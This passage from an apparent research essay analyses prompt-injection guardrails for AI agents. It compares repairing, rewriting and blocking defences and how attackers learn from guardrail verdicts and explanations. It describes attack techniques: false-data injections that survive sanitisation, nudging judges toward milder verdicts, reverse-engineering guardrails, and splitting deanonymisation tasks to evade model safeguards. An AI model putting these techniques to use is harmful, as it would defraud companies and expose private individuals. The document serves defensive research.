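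Rewriting adds some protection beyond detection. In a separate test, an adaptive attacker got past the checking model in 99% of artificial cases when the model checked each text as a whole. SIC's rewriting stopped many of those texts from working as instructions, and only four of 144 attacks succeeded across the banking tasks.

SIC also interferes with legitimate tasks. With no attack present, GPT-4o completed 55.67% of its tasks when using SIC and 79.38% when using PromptGuard, a detector that let one of the standard attacks succeed 26.03% of the time. SIC tends to remove phrases such as "please note that", which are common in ordinary documents.

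The 0% and 15% figures count only runs in which the agent made the tool call the attacker wanted. They don't measure what else the attacker's text changed, so they are not estimates of s.

### Facts that remain after the commands have gone

Walter and colleagues expect attacks that consist only of false data to get past SIC. In one of their examples, SIC can turn a request to pay an amount into a statement that payment can be made, and some models then fail to pay a genuine bill. In the invoice case, the same change would turn "please pay into this account" into "payment can be made into this account". This removes the command but keeps the attacker's account number, and the agent still has the employee's own instruction to pay.

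Some systems keep the facts on purpose. The sanitiser in *VIGIL* (2026) rewrites tool descriptions to remove orders and false urgency but keeps what they state about the tool. This is sensible when the facts are true. A sanitiser can often recognise an order from its wording, but it can't tell from an account number alone whose account it is.

A rewriter that keeps a document useful also tends to keep its misleading claims. In *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked an agent by putting plausible but misleading claims into documents it had to assess. Two defences that alter the text, one of which used GPT-5 to rewrite it neutrally, still let between 51% and 63% of the attacks succeed.

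A guardrail can avoid this by checking the account instead of the sentence. *SPILLWAY* refuses a payment if the account number appears only in free text, such as the body of an email. It accepts an account that the user named or that a tool returned in a dedicated field, such as the recipient of a past transaction. A second model can reinstate some refused payments, but never one to an account in a passage that the filter has removed.

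*SPILLWAY* keeps the deleted text as evidence, which answers part of the case for blocking. In one test, which involved paying a bill, the second model approved a transfer to the attacker's account when there was no filter. The filter removed the text containing that account, so the software never checked the account with the second model.

In 2,847 runs under AgentDojo's standard attack, no action reached a recipient chosen by the attacker. The rate was 1.4% on a held-out set of 144 banking attacks that another researcher's program had optimised against a different defence. That figure includes a transfer that AgentDojo's own scoring missed.

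This protection covers only where an action goes. *SPILLWAY* does not guarantee that the agent pays the right supplier the correct amount, or that the statements in its report are true. Its main attack score also leaves out tasks in which the attacker only wants the agent to repeat his text.

### Revising a plan round by round

A guardrail that repairs plans usually gets more than one chance. Zang and colleagues tested whether later chances help as much as the first. They wrote 112 tasks, such as reviewing a CV or a loan application, across 16 fields. The attacker controlled one document and wanted a favourable decision. The agent's tools returned truthful results, which could include evidence against the attacker.

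The agents ran on GPT-5.1 and used four kinds of feedback. ReAct relies on the results of tool calls. Self-Refine adds the model's criticism of its own plan, Reflexion adds written reflections that the agent keeps, and CRITIC adds facts from independent sources. For each round, Zang and colleagues measured what share of the runs that still favored the attacker at the start were corrected. The share was 46% in the first round, 13% in the second and 7% in the third.

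At these rates, about 44% of biased runs (0.54 × 0.87 × 0.93) remain biased after all three rounds. If every round had corrected 46% of the runs that were still biased, only 16% would have remained biased.

Later rounds seem to correct less than the first even on cases the first would have corrected, so the difference isn't only that the first round leaves them the hard cases. To test this, Zang and colleagues forced the agent to keep its bias through the first round and then let the later rounds proceed as usual. If later rounds were just as good at correcting easy cases, attack success should have changed little, but it rose by 29.9 percentage points. Of the 46 runs in every 100 that the first round would have corrected, the later rounds apparently caught only about 16. The same intervention in the second and third rounds raised attack success by 9.0 and 3.8 points.

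The test may exaggerate the effect because it forces the agent to keep its recommendation after reading contrary evidence. This leaves a poor answer to that evidence in the agent's history, which could make the bias harder to remove.

The attack also succeeded more often when it could influence the agent's first plan. The same text succeeded in 43.5% of cases when the agent read it before planning, but in only 29.9% when the agent read it after the third round, even though the same number of feedback rounds followed in both cases.

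A stronger influence isn't always better for him, however. Zang and colleagues wrote four versions of the first plan for each task and kept everything else the same:

| First plan | Corrected in the first round | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Leans against the attacker | 89.5% | 6.0% |
| Neutral | 69.0% | 17.3% |
| Mildly biased towards him | 44.2% | 45.1% |
| Strongly biased towards him | 52.0% | 37.4% |

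The strongly biased plan was probably easier to spot because it largely ignored the proper criteria for the decision, which the mildly biased plan kept. This fits the argument that repair favours modest attacks, but the milder attack was modest only in its method, since the attacker wanted the same decision in both cases.

Zang and colleagues then exploited this weakness with an attack that used small, plausible shifts in the first plan. Across six agent designs and five models, it succeeded in 76.1% of cases when the attacker could see outlines of the agent's plans beforehand and in 72.0% when the attacker couldn't. First-round feedback corrected only 21% and 25% of the biased runs. CaMeL was the most effective of six added defences, but about half of the attacks still succeeded against it, presumably because it doesn't stop a false claim from influencing a judgement.

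More evidence lowered attack success more than anything else did. Attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time when the tools returned no evidence against the attacker, 43.5% when the agent looked for evidence itself, and 18.3% when it was given all the relevant evidence. A guardrail might therefore repair a plan better by adding a check (insertion, in the terms of edit automata), such as comparing the new account with past payments, than by deleting a step (suppression).

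### What the agent has already concluded

A repair can also fail because of what the agent wrote before the guardrail acted. Zang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 43.5% of the time against agents that kept their full history and 30.7% against agents that kept only the task and the latest round. Replacing the passages that supported the attacker with neutral text, while keeping the rest of the history, lowered the rate to 27.2%.

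They also tried a practical version of this against their own attack. After every round, a small model condensed the history into a record of steps, tool calls and evidence, leaving out the agent's reasoning. With Reflexion as the agent design, the attack's success rate fell from 82% to 35% when the attacker had observed the agent's plans, and from 73% to 28% when he hadn't.

Applying these results to TRIAD is an inference, because they come from planning-feedback loops rather than security guardrails. Tri-Guard checks for attacks, which most of that feedback did not, so it should catch a crude injection far more often than 46% of the time. TRIAD also removes rejected plans from its history, but it keeps any plan that Tri-Guard wrongly approves, and that plan could influence later steps.

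TRIAD's figures neither confirm nor contradict the pattern. Tri-Guard settled about 62% of the cases that needed a second check, a lower share than at the first check, but those cases may have been harder.

Better evidence comes from a guardrail built for prompt injection. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure how much a proposed action Y depends on each part X of the agent's context C:

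Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

Suppose the agent would create a forwarding rule with probability 0.9 after reading the whole context, 0.6 without the employee's request, and 0.01 without the supplier's email. With natural logarithms, Δ is about 0.4 for the request and 4.5 for the email, so the email influences the action much more than the request does. When a tool result outweighs the user's request, a model removes the instructions from that result. The software also replaces the agent's later reasoning with a placeholder, and the agent plans again.

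Averaged over all their models and attacks, attacks succeeded 0.29% of the time with the placeholder and 1.75% without it. Both rates are low, but leaving the old reasoning in place made attacks six times as likely to succeed. The agent also did very slightly better on ordinary tasks with the placeholder.

A high Δ doesn't show whether a value has been altered. The employee asked for a payment, and the agent has to take the account number from the email, whether that number is the supplier's or the attacker's. Removing the email would make the proposed payment less likely in either case. Kim and colleagues also warn that an attacker could spread his influence over several documents so that none of them stands out.

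### Inference from redacted data

When a guardrail repairs an outgoing message, it removes or masks sensitive items. It may miss some, and the items it leaves may be enough to work out the ones it removed.

Redaction tools commonly miss sensitive details even when nobody is trying to hide them. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) tested a redaction tool of the same name on 480 artificial screens of the kind a software developer might share with an assistant. The tool removed 889 of the 968 secrets and personal details that were still legible, or 91.8%. Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool, removed 58.1%. On types of screen that the designers had held back for testing, PerceptFence removed 97.4% but kept only 76.3% of the words that the assistant needed for its task. It neutralised about 40% of a separate set of 9,600 cases built to evade redaction.

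Inference is harder to prevent, because every item that remains may be harmless on its own. Suppose a guardrail removes the customer's name from a sales record but leaves the town, the month and the amount. If the seller has 10,000 customers, and these details match 1 in 20, 1 in 50 and 1 in 100 of them independently, the expected number of other customers who fit is:

10,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 0.1

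The record then usually points to a single customer, although a filter that searches for names would find nothing wrong with it.

This kind of matching used to take a specialist. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on it in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. One test used the Netflix Prize data, film ratings that Netflix had released without names. With the sparsest clues, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. In another test, agents sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked. Ko and colleagues also had agents identify people from redacted conversations with AI systems.

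Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary commercial models with web search to try to identify scientists from a public set of interviews that Anthropic had conducted. The models linked six of 24 interviews to specific published works, which in some cases identified the scientist. The models' safeguards didn't prevent this, because Li could split the job into harmless-looking requests.

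*AgentDoxx* (2026) reports that removing named identifiers is still standard practice for large releases of text. *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025) evaluates redacted text for leaks beyond explicit identifiers. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that redaction can remove specified items and lower the risk by some unknown amount, but can't support a claim that the text is private. Whether a sentence reveals private information depends on what the reader already knows.

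A guardrail has less of that context than the attacker, who may have received other messages from the same company. If one repaired reply contains dates and next week's contains amounts, the attacker can combine them.

### Why a disclosure cannot be undone

Ligatti and colleagues give a formal reason to treat disclosure differently from other harms. They call a policy a safety property if a run that has broken it can never return to compliance. In symbols, with σ;τ meaning the run σ followed by the further actions τ:

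if σ breaks P, then σ;τ breaks P for every τ

Access control is their example. Once a program has read a forbidden file, it cannot "un-access" it. A rule that the program must release whatever it acquires is different, because the program can always do so in the next step.

The residuals in the invoice case differ in the same way. The company can delete a forwarding rule and restore the old account as the default. It may get a payment back if it notices quickly. But once the attacker has read the payment history, the agent can't undo the disclosure. The company also can't make that history useless to him, as it could with a leaked password by changing it.

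A guardrail therefore has to repair a leak before the data leave. It is more likely to succeed if it holds outgoing messages until the end of a run, as the hand-drawn automaton holds the apples until the customer pays. It can then check all the messages together, with the whole run as evidence. This wouldn't help with leaks across separate runs, and it fails when the agent needs a reply before it can continue, as when it loads a web page.

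Irreversibility also affects how repair compares with blocking. A company might accept a repair that sometimes leaves a wrong setting if someone checks the settings every evening, because h is then small. An evening check doesn't reduce h for a disclosure, so the same s results in more harm.

### An experiment that would measure residual harm

Existing tests miss most of what a repair leaves behind. TRIAD's tests used tools without arguments, SIC's counted only the attacker's chosen tool call, and Zang and colleagues scored only the final decision. No published study appears to have measured the total harm that remains after a guardrail repairs an attack.

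A direct test would use tasks with real choices of recipient, amount and content, in a simulated company where every tool call has an effect. The tester would run each task in two versions, one with the attacker's additions (x) and one without them (x₀). In the attacked version, the software would save a copy of the run at the moment when the guardrail decides to repair. The tester would then continue from that copy in two ways:

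- The guardrail repairs the input or plan, and the agent carries on.
- The same detector has to choose between allow and refuse, with its threshold set to stop no more legitimate work than the repairing version does.

Everything before the verdict is the same, so any difference comes from the response. Each continuation needs to be run several times, since an agent may act differently each time.

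Before the test, the tester would put a value on each of the attacker's goals. Afterwards, a scorer would compare the whole outcome with the clean runs, including every argument, outgoing message, stored setting and statement in the agent's report. If h is the total value of the attacker's goals, then for the cases in which the guardrail chose to repair:

s = (average harm after repair − average harm in clean runs) / h

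The continuations with only two verdicts give q by the same formula, so a single experiment would test whether s is smaller than q.

Suppose the attacker's three goals in the invoice case are worth 1,200 euros (the payment), 300 euros (the payment history) and 500 euros (the forwarding rule), so h is 2,000. In 100 repaired runs, the agent pays the attacker 30 times, sends the history 20 times and never creates the rule, while the clean runs do no harm. The average harm is 0.30 × 1,200 + 0.20 × 300 = 420 euros, so s is 0.21. A scorer who required all three goals would report an attack success rate of zero.

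Two kinds of residual need extra steps to detect. To catch lasting changes, testers should have the agent do a second, harmless task in the same simulated company some time later. To catch inference, they should have another model try to work out the removed data from the messages the agent sent. That model should also guess without the messages, because some secrets are easy to guess.

The choice of attacks matters more than any of this. The set should include standard templates, false claims without instructions, and obvious requests paired with subtle ones. It should also include attacks that have been revised to get as much as possible through the repair. The tester should report s separately for each kind, because a real attacker will use whatever works best, and an average would hide how well that attack works.

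If harm is all or nothing, about 200 repaired runs per guardrail are enough to distinguish an s of 0.1 from an s of 0.2 with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeated runs of the same task count for less than the same number of runs on different tasks.

Researchers could also use signs of influence that are easier to measure. Kim and colleagues showed that Δ for the injected text falls sharply after their repair, and *AgentSentry* (2026) compares the agent's next action on the original context with its next action on a cleaned one. Such measures can show that the attacker's text still affects the agent, but they can't price the effect. The prices in the full experiment are also partly a matter of judgement, especially for disclosed data, so testers should publish the counts for each residual and let companies apply their own prices.

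## What an attacker learns from a graded response

An attacker who finds out how the guardrail handled his last email can write a better one, so anything he observes may raise s, the chance that an attack survives a repair. Those who favour repair want the guardrail to explain its decisions because an explanation helps the agent finish the user's task, but the same explanation may also help the attacker.

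He can learn from the verdict (allow, repair or refuse) and from the explanation that comes with it.

### Bits per attempt

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A guardrail with two verdicts therefore reveals at most 1 bit per attempt, and a guardrail with three reveals at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The usual figure is lower because some verdicts are more common than others. If verdict i has probability pᵢ, the average is:

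H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

The modest attack in the earlier example had a 10% chance of being allowed, 60% of being repaired and 30% of being refused, so the attacker learns an average of 1.30 bits from each verdict. A two-verdict guardrail that allowed half of the repaired cases and refused the other half would allow 40% and refuse 60%, which reduces the average to 0.97 bits.

A third verdict speeds up an attacker's search, but not by much. Suppose he wants to know which of 1,000 possible settings a guardrail uses. With two verdicts he needs at least ten attempts, because nine attempts can produce only 512 different sequences of verdicts. With three he needs at least seven. An explanation can reveal far more than a verdict, and if the guardrail gave a different explanation for each setting, a single attempt would be enough.

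*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) tested three kinds of attack, including jailbreaks and attempts to extract hidden instructions, on seven chatbot models. Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the probabilities behind the answers needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's reasoning needed a few dozen. Doubling the useful information roughly halved the number of queries for attackers who revised their prompts after each reply, but not for those who merely paraphrased their prompts without using the replies.

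However, the verdict alone is sometimes enough for an attack to succeed. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested judges whose answers lead to one of four actions: pass, review, block, or send the user to a support service. An automatic search had up to eight queries to get a blocked request passed. Against Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the search succeeded on 5 of 50 requests when it saw the probabilities and 4 of 50 when it saw only the action. Against GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded on 11 and 14, respectively. Chance could explain both differences, although successful searches against Jev took a median of four queries with the probabilities and six without them.

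*CAITLYN* (2026) reports a similar result for a defence that writes its own detection rules. An attacker who could read the rules and had up to five tries, with a yes-or-no answer after each, got 38 of 113 previously blocked attacks through. Another 50 couldn't get through because they had to contain text that the rules matched.

### What different attackers can see

The amount of information matters only if it reaches the attacker.

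| Attacker | Sees the verdict | Sees the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an email and waits | Only through its effects | Only if the agent repeats it in a reply |
| Runs a tool that the agent keeps calling | Often, from what the agent does next | Sometimes, if the agent passes it on |
| Reads the whole conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Tests on his own copy of the guardrail | Yes | Yes |

An attacker who only plants text is in the weakest position. *From Shield to Target* (2026) assumes that he can't see the guardrail's instructions, the agent's task or its internal state, and can't make the agent visit his page. But he can practise beforehand on a substitute guardrail and read its full output.

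Repair gives the email sender a little more information than blocking does. In the invoice case, he can check whether the money arrived, whether he received the payment history and whether the company's mail is reaching his address. He can learn up to 3 bits from these three results and can tell which request the guardrail removed. If the guardrail had discarded the whole email, he would have seen nothing and couldn't have known whether the email was blocked or never processed.

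The agent can also reveal the guardrail's explanation. It might tell the supplier that it paid the invoice but couldn't create a forwarding rule because the rule would send mail outside the company. A guardrail that repairs plans should therefore check outgoing replies for its own feedback as well as for private data.

An attacker who controls a live tool can react during the run. *CARI* (2026), which tested coding agents, describes a malicious source that adapts its replies to the agent's current state and retries failed attacks. In its tests, rewording three attacks that Codex and Claude Code had mostly resisted raised their success rates from 0–13.3% to 33.3–73.3%.

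An attacker who can query a guardrail repeatedly can also build his own approximation of it. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports that this takes only modest resources. He can then test attacks privately, where the defender can't count his failed attempts, and hiding the guardrail's explanations from him no longer helps much.

### The padding oracle

*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that an attacker could use a server's one-bit error messages to read encrypted messages without the key. Several internet protocols encrypted messages in fixed-size blocks, often of eight bytes, and filled the last block with padding in a set pattern, such as one byte with the value 1 or two bytes with the value 2. The server decrypted each message and reported an error if the padding was wrong.

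The attacker takes an encrypted block and puts a block of his own in front of it. In the encryption mode these protocols used, the server combines the front block with the decrypted one, so changing the last byte of his own block changes the last byte the server checks. He tries different values until the error disappears. The last byte has then most likely become 1, and since he knows what he added, he can calculate what it was before. He repeats this for each of the other bytes.

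The attacker needs 128 attempts per byte on average, or 1,024 for a block of eight bytes. The block contains 64 bits, so each reply gives him only a sixteenth of a bit on average. He can still read the whole message because the server lets him keep trying.

The protocols differed in how they handled an error, much as guardrails do:

- In WTLS, a version for mobile phones, the server sent a warning and usually kept the session open, because starting a new one was expensive for a phone. The attack worked perfectly.
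- In TLS, the server ended the session. An attacker trying to learn one byte had a 1 in 256 chance of guessing it before he lost the session.
- In IPsec, the server discarded the message and wrote a note in its log. Vaudenay thought an attacker might still be able to detect the server's inactivity, which would give him the same bit.

A guardrail that repairs a plan and continues is closest to WTLS. It avoids restarting the run, but lets an attacker who can watch the run try again immediately. A guardrail that ends the run is closer to TLS, though an attacker who can send more emails can start new runs.

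Vaudenay's remedy was to check a message's authenticity before checking its padding. The server then rejects a forged message whatever its padding, so the error no longer reveals anything about the secret.

The comparison is limited because a guardrail that relies on a model, unlike a padding check, can give different answers to the same input. An attacker who probes a guardrail also usually learns its rules rather than a secret message.

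A refusal can itself reveal private data. Suppose an agent may disclose customers' balances unless they exceed 10,000 euros. When the guardrail withholds a balance, the person asking learns that it is above 10,000. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a solution for databases called simulatable auditing. The system uses only the questions and answers so far to decide whether to answer, so the person asking could have predicted a refusal and learns nothing from it. A guardrail that withheld every balance would meet this standard.

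### The rejected rent payment

In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied what a guardrail can safely explain to an agent when an attacker also reads the explanation. Their guardrail can only approve or reject an action, but the agent can revise a rejected action, so a useful rejection message can lead to a repair.

Their main example is close to the invoice case. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent from 1,100 to 1,200 euros, and an attacker has added an instruction to pay it into a new account. The agent proposes a single change that includes both the new amount and the new account, and the guardrail rejects it. The result depends on the message:

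| Type of message | What it contains | What the agent does | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | The request can't be completed as it stands | Gives up on the rent increase | Learns only that the guardrail rejected the call |
| Explanatory | The new account appears only in the notice, and a recipient must appear in at least two records | Looks for a second record | Forges a second record and gets the payment |
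| Grounded in the user's request | The last rent payment went to the old account, and the request covers the amount but not the recipient | Changes only the amount | Finds no condition that he can meet with a false claim |

In recorded runs of this scenario, the agent completed the rent increase in none of five attempts with a fixed message and in four of five with FORK's messages.

Man and colleagues gave the guardrail some general rules, then improved it by having it compete with an automated attacker. Both sides kept written lists of lessons, and no model's weights changed. Each training episode paired a harmful goal with a legitimate one in the same simulated world. The attacker had five attempts at each harmful goal and read every message the guardrail sent to the agent. A program then checked which goals had been achieved. When an attack succeeded after a rejection, another model looked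 for the mistake in the guardrail's decision or its message. When the user's task succeeded after a rejection, the message became an example of what to keep.

This training used only 65 pairs of goals. One lesson from it covers confidential lists, such as a company's approved recipients. The guardrail may confirm that a proposed recipient isn't on the list, but it shouldn't comment on other candidates, because enough denials would reveal who is on it.

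### Attack success with a reader

The main test, FORK-World, has 677 scenarios adapted from published benchmarks. In 474 of them a genuine user has a task for the agent, and in the other 203 the attacker makes the request. Each scenario allows five attempts, and an attack counts as successful if any of them works. The averages below cover only the 474 scenarios with a genuine user. They are taken across three agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3-Next-80B.

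| Guardrail | Attack success | Task success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 84.6% |
| TS-Guard, the strongest competitor | 55.0% | 82.6% |
| FORK, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.1% | 86.3% |

TS-Guard looked much stronger against fixed attacks. With the Qwen agent, attacks succeeded in 5.3% of cases on AgentDojo, which uses fixed injections, compared with 54.6% on FORK-World. Part of this gap arises because the FORK-World attacker reads the full analysis that TS-Guard sends to the agent. But that attacker also has other capabilities that fixed injections don't allow.

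The comparison with TS-Guard doesn't isolate the effect of the messages either, because FORK also makes better decisions. Man and colleagues therefore tested several versions on the same guardrail model, Qwen3-32B, with the Qwen agent:

| Version | Attack success | Task success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanations with hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% |
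| FORK | 31.1% | 68.4% |
| FORK, trained against an attacker who couldn't read the messages | 39.5% | 61.9% |

The hand-written rules sensibly barred the guardrail from revealing how it detects attacks and from suggesting anything an attacker could satisfy merely by making a claim. Explanations written under these rules still raised attack success by 9 points and the agent's task completion by only 1.5 points. This is a serious concern for systems that send the agent detailed feedback, such as TRIAD.

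Some of the 9 points may come from retries by the agent. An explanation makes the agent more likely to try again, which gives even a fixed injection another chance. On AgentDojo, where the attacks were fixed in advance and no attacker read the messages, the same change raised attack success from 1.2% to 2.7%.

FORK's task completion rate was 9.8 points higher than the silent version's, while its attack success rate was only 0.8 points higher, a difference of about four scenarios that could easily be chance. The last row suggests that the guardrail needed to be trained against an attacker who reads its messages. But Man and colleagues trained each version only once, so another training run might give somewhat different figures.

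Another comparison, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail model, kept FORK's learned decision rules and changed only the messages. Replacing the fixed message with FORK's own messages raised task success under attack from 60.1% to 86.1%, while attack success barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.1%. This is the strongest evidence that a guardrail can explain its decisions without helping an attacker.

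### Why the user's request is safer ground

A message that refers to the user's request helps the agent, which may have lost track of what the user wanted. The attacker gains little from it. He already knows that he asked for a new account, and learning that the user didn't ask for one doesn't help him forge a request, because he can't change the guardrail's copy.

An attacker can satisfy the rule about two records by inventing a second one, but the agent can honestly satisfy it only if a second record exists. A long explanation can therefore be safer than a short one if it describes conditions that only trusted sources can meet. Vaudenay's remedy works similarly because the server's response to a forged message depends on a check that the attacker can't pass.

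Grounded messages are weak when the user's request doesn't settle the question. In the invoice case, the employee told the agent to pay the bill but didn't name an account. The guardrail could point to the account in the company's records, but a new supplier's account wouldn't be there.

The message may also contain private data. In the recorded rent example, it included the amount and account number of the existing payment. The attacker in that test had already seen both in a tool's result, so he learned nothing new, but an outsider who saw only the message would have learned both.

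The study also gives both sides unusual advantages. The attacker can read the conversation, rewrite the user's request before the agent sees it, and alter tool results while the agent works. An ordinary email sender can do none of this, so the 78.4% is a poor guide to how often an email attack would succeed. The guardrail receives an untouched copy of the user's request and an accurate description of the agent's tools. Many real systems would have to add a protected channel to deliver that copy.

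### Pushing for a milder verdict

Besides using the guardrail's responses to find what it will accept, an attacker may try to influence the verdict itself. When the guardrail can repair as well as accept or refuse, he can aim for a repair verdict, which is easier to reach than full acceptance.

Suppose a guardrail gives each action a risk score between 0 and 1. It refuses anything above 0.8, repairs anything from 0.4 to 0.8 and allows the rest. An attacker whose action scores 0.9 needs to lower the score by only 0.1 to get a repair. If the guardrail could only allow or refuse, with a cut-off at 0.6, the attacker would need to lower the score by 0.3, but the action would then go through unchanged. If 40% of the harm survives a repair, the smaller change may be worthwhile for the attacker.

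TRIAD is meant to repair ordinary injections, so the greater risk is a user who adds a legitimate task to a harmful request to make the request look injected.

Li and colleagues provide the closest evidence on graded verdicts. Jev flagged 79 of 100 harmful requests. Their most effective softening method changed the action for 19 of these, but 12 moved only from block to review, while 7 reached pass. Some of the changes may have been correct, because softening reduced what was requested. Review also sends the case to a person, which is much safer than automatic repair.

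How easily an attacker can influence a judge depends on the task. False claims that another system had already cleared the content never got a harmful request past Jev, but they worked for 19% to 29% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged. Li and colleagues suggest that judges are more vulnerable when no single clue is decisive. In this respect, a fraudulent invoice is more like a phishing email than an openly harmful request.

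*One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) reports that irrelevant text can shift small decision models from block to allow. The tests had only those two verdicts, so they don't show whether the same models would shift to repair more easily than to allow.

The two studies' results differ on whether a guardrail could detect the change. All seven requests that reached pass in the Jev test had low confidence scores, so a rule that sends uncertain cases to a person would have caught them. Azizi and colleagues found that the decisions reversed by an attack looked about as confident as the original ones. In their tests, sending the least certain 10% of ordinary traffic for review would have reduced wrongly allowed cases only from 60% to 54%. Repairing uncertain cases would also miss most of these attacks.

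An attacker who wants disruption can instead try to make the guardrail flag harmless requests. Li and colleagues found that one added sentence raised the share of harmless requests that three GLM models flagged from 9–12% to 19–31%. It had little effect on Jev or the GPT models.

### A test with three verdicts

No published study appears to have measured whether a third verdict helps an attacker learn faster. A good test would use the same detector, agent and tasks throughout, and run each attack against a guardrail with two verdicts and one with three. It would also vary what the attacker sees after each attempt:

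- nothing at all;
- only the effects, such as whether a payment arrived;
- the effects and the verdict;
- the effects, the verdict and the explanation.

The agent would receive the same explanation for the same guardrail verdict, whether or not the attacker could read it. An explanation can help an attacker who reads it, and it can also create extra chances for the attack by encouraging the agent to try again. This experiment would separate those two effects, which the FORK results can't fully do. Testing the attacker who sees nothing would show how much repeated attempts achieve without learning.

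The tester would measure the harm after each attempt, using the prices from the experiment for s. For attacks that the guardrail refused at first, the tester would also record how many later versions it repaired, how many it allowed, and how much harm each caused. Counting only milder verdicts would be misleading, because a guardrail should respond more mildly to an attack that has become less harmful.

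The test would need about 430 scenarios in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between attack success rates of 30% and 39%, the gap that FORK's hand-written explanations produced. It should include guardrails that give fixed, detailed and grounded explanations. Comparing attackers who see only the effects with those who also see the verdict matters most for email attacks, because hiding the verdict achieves little if the attacker can already infer it from the payment and the missing forwarding rule.
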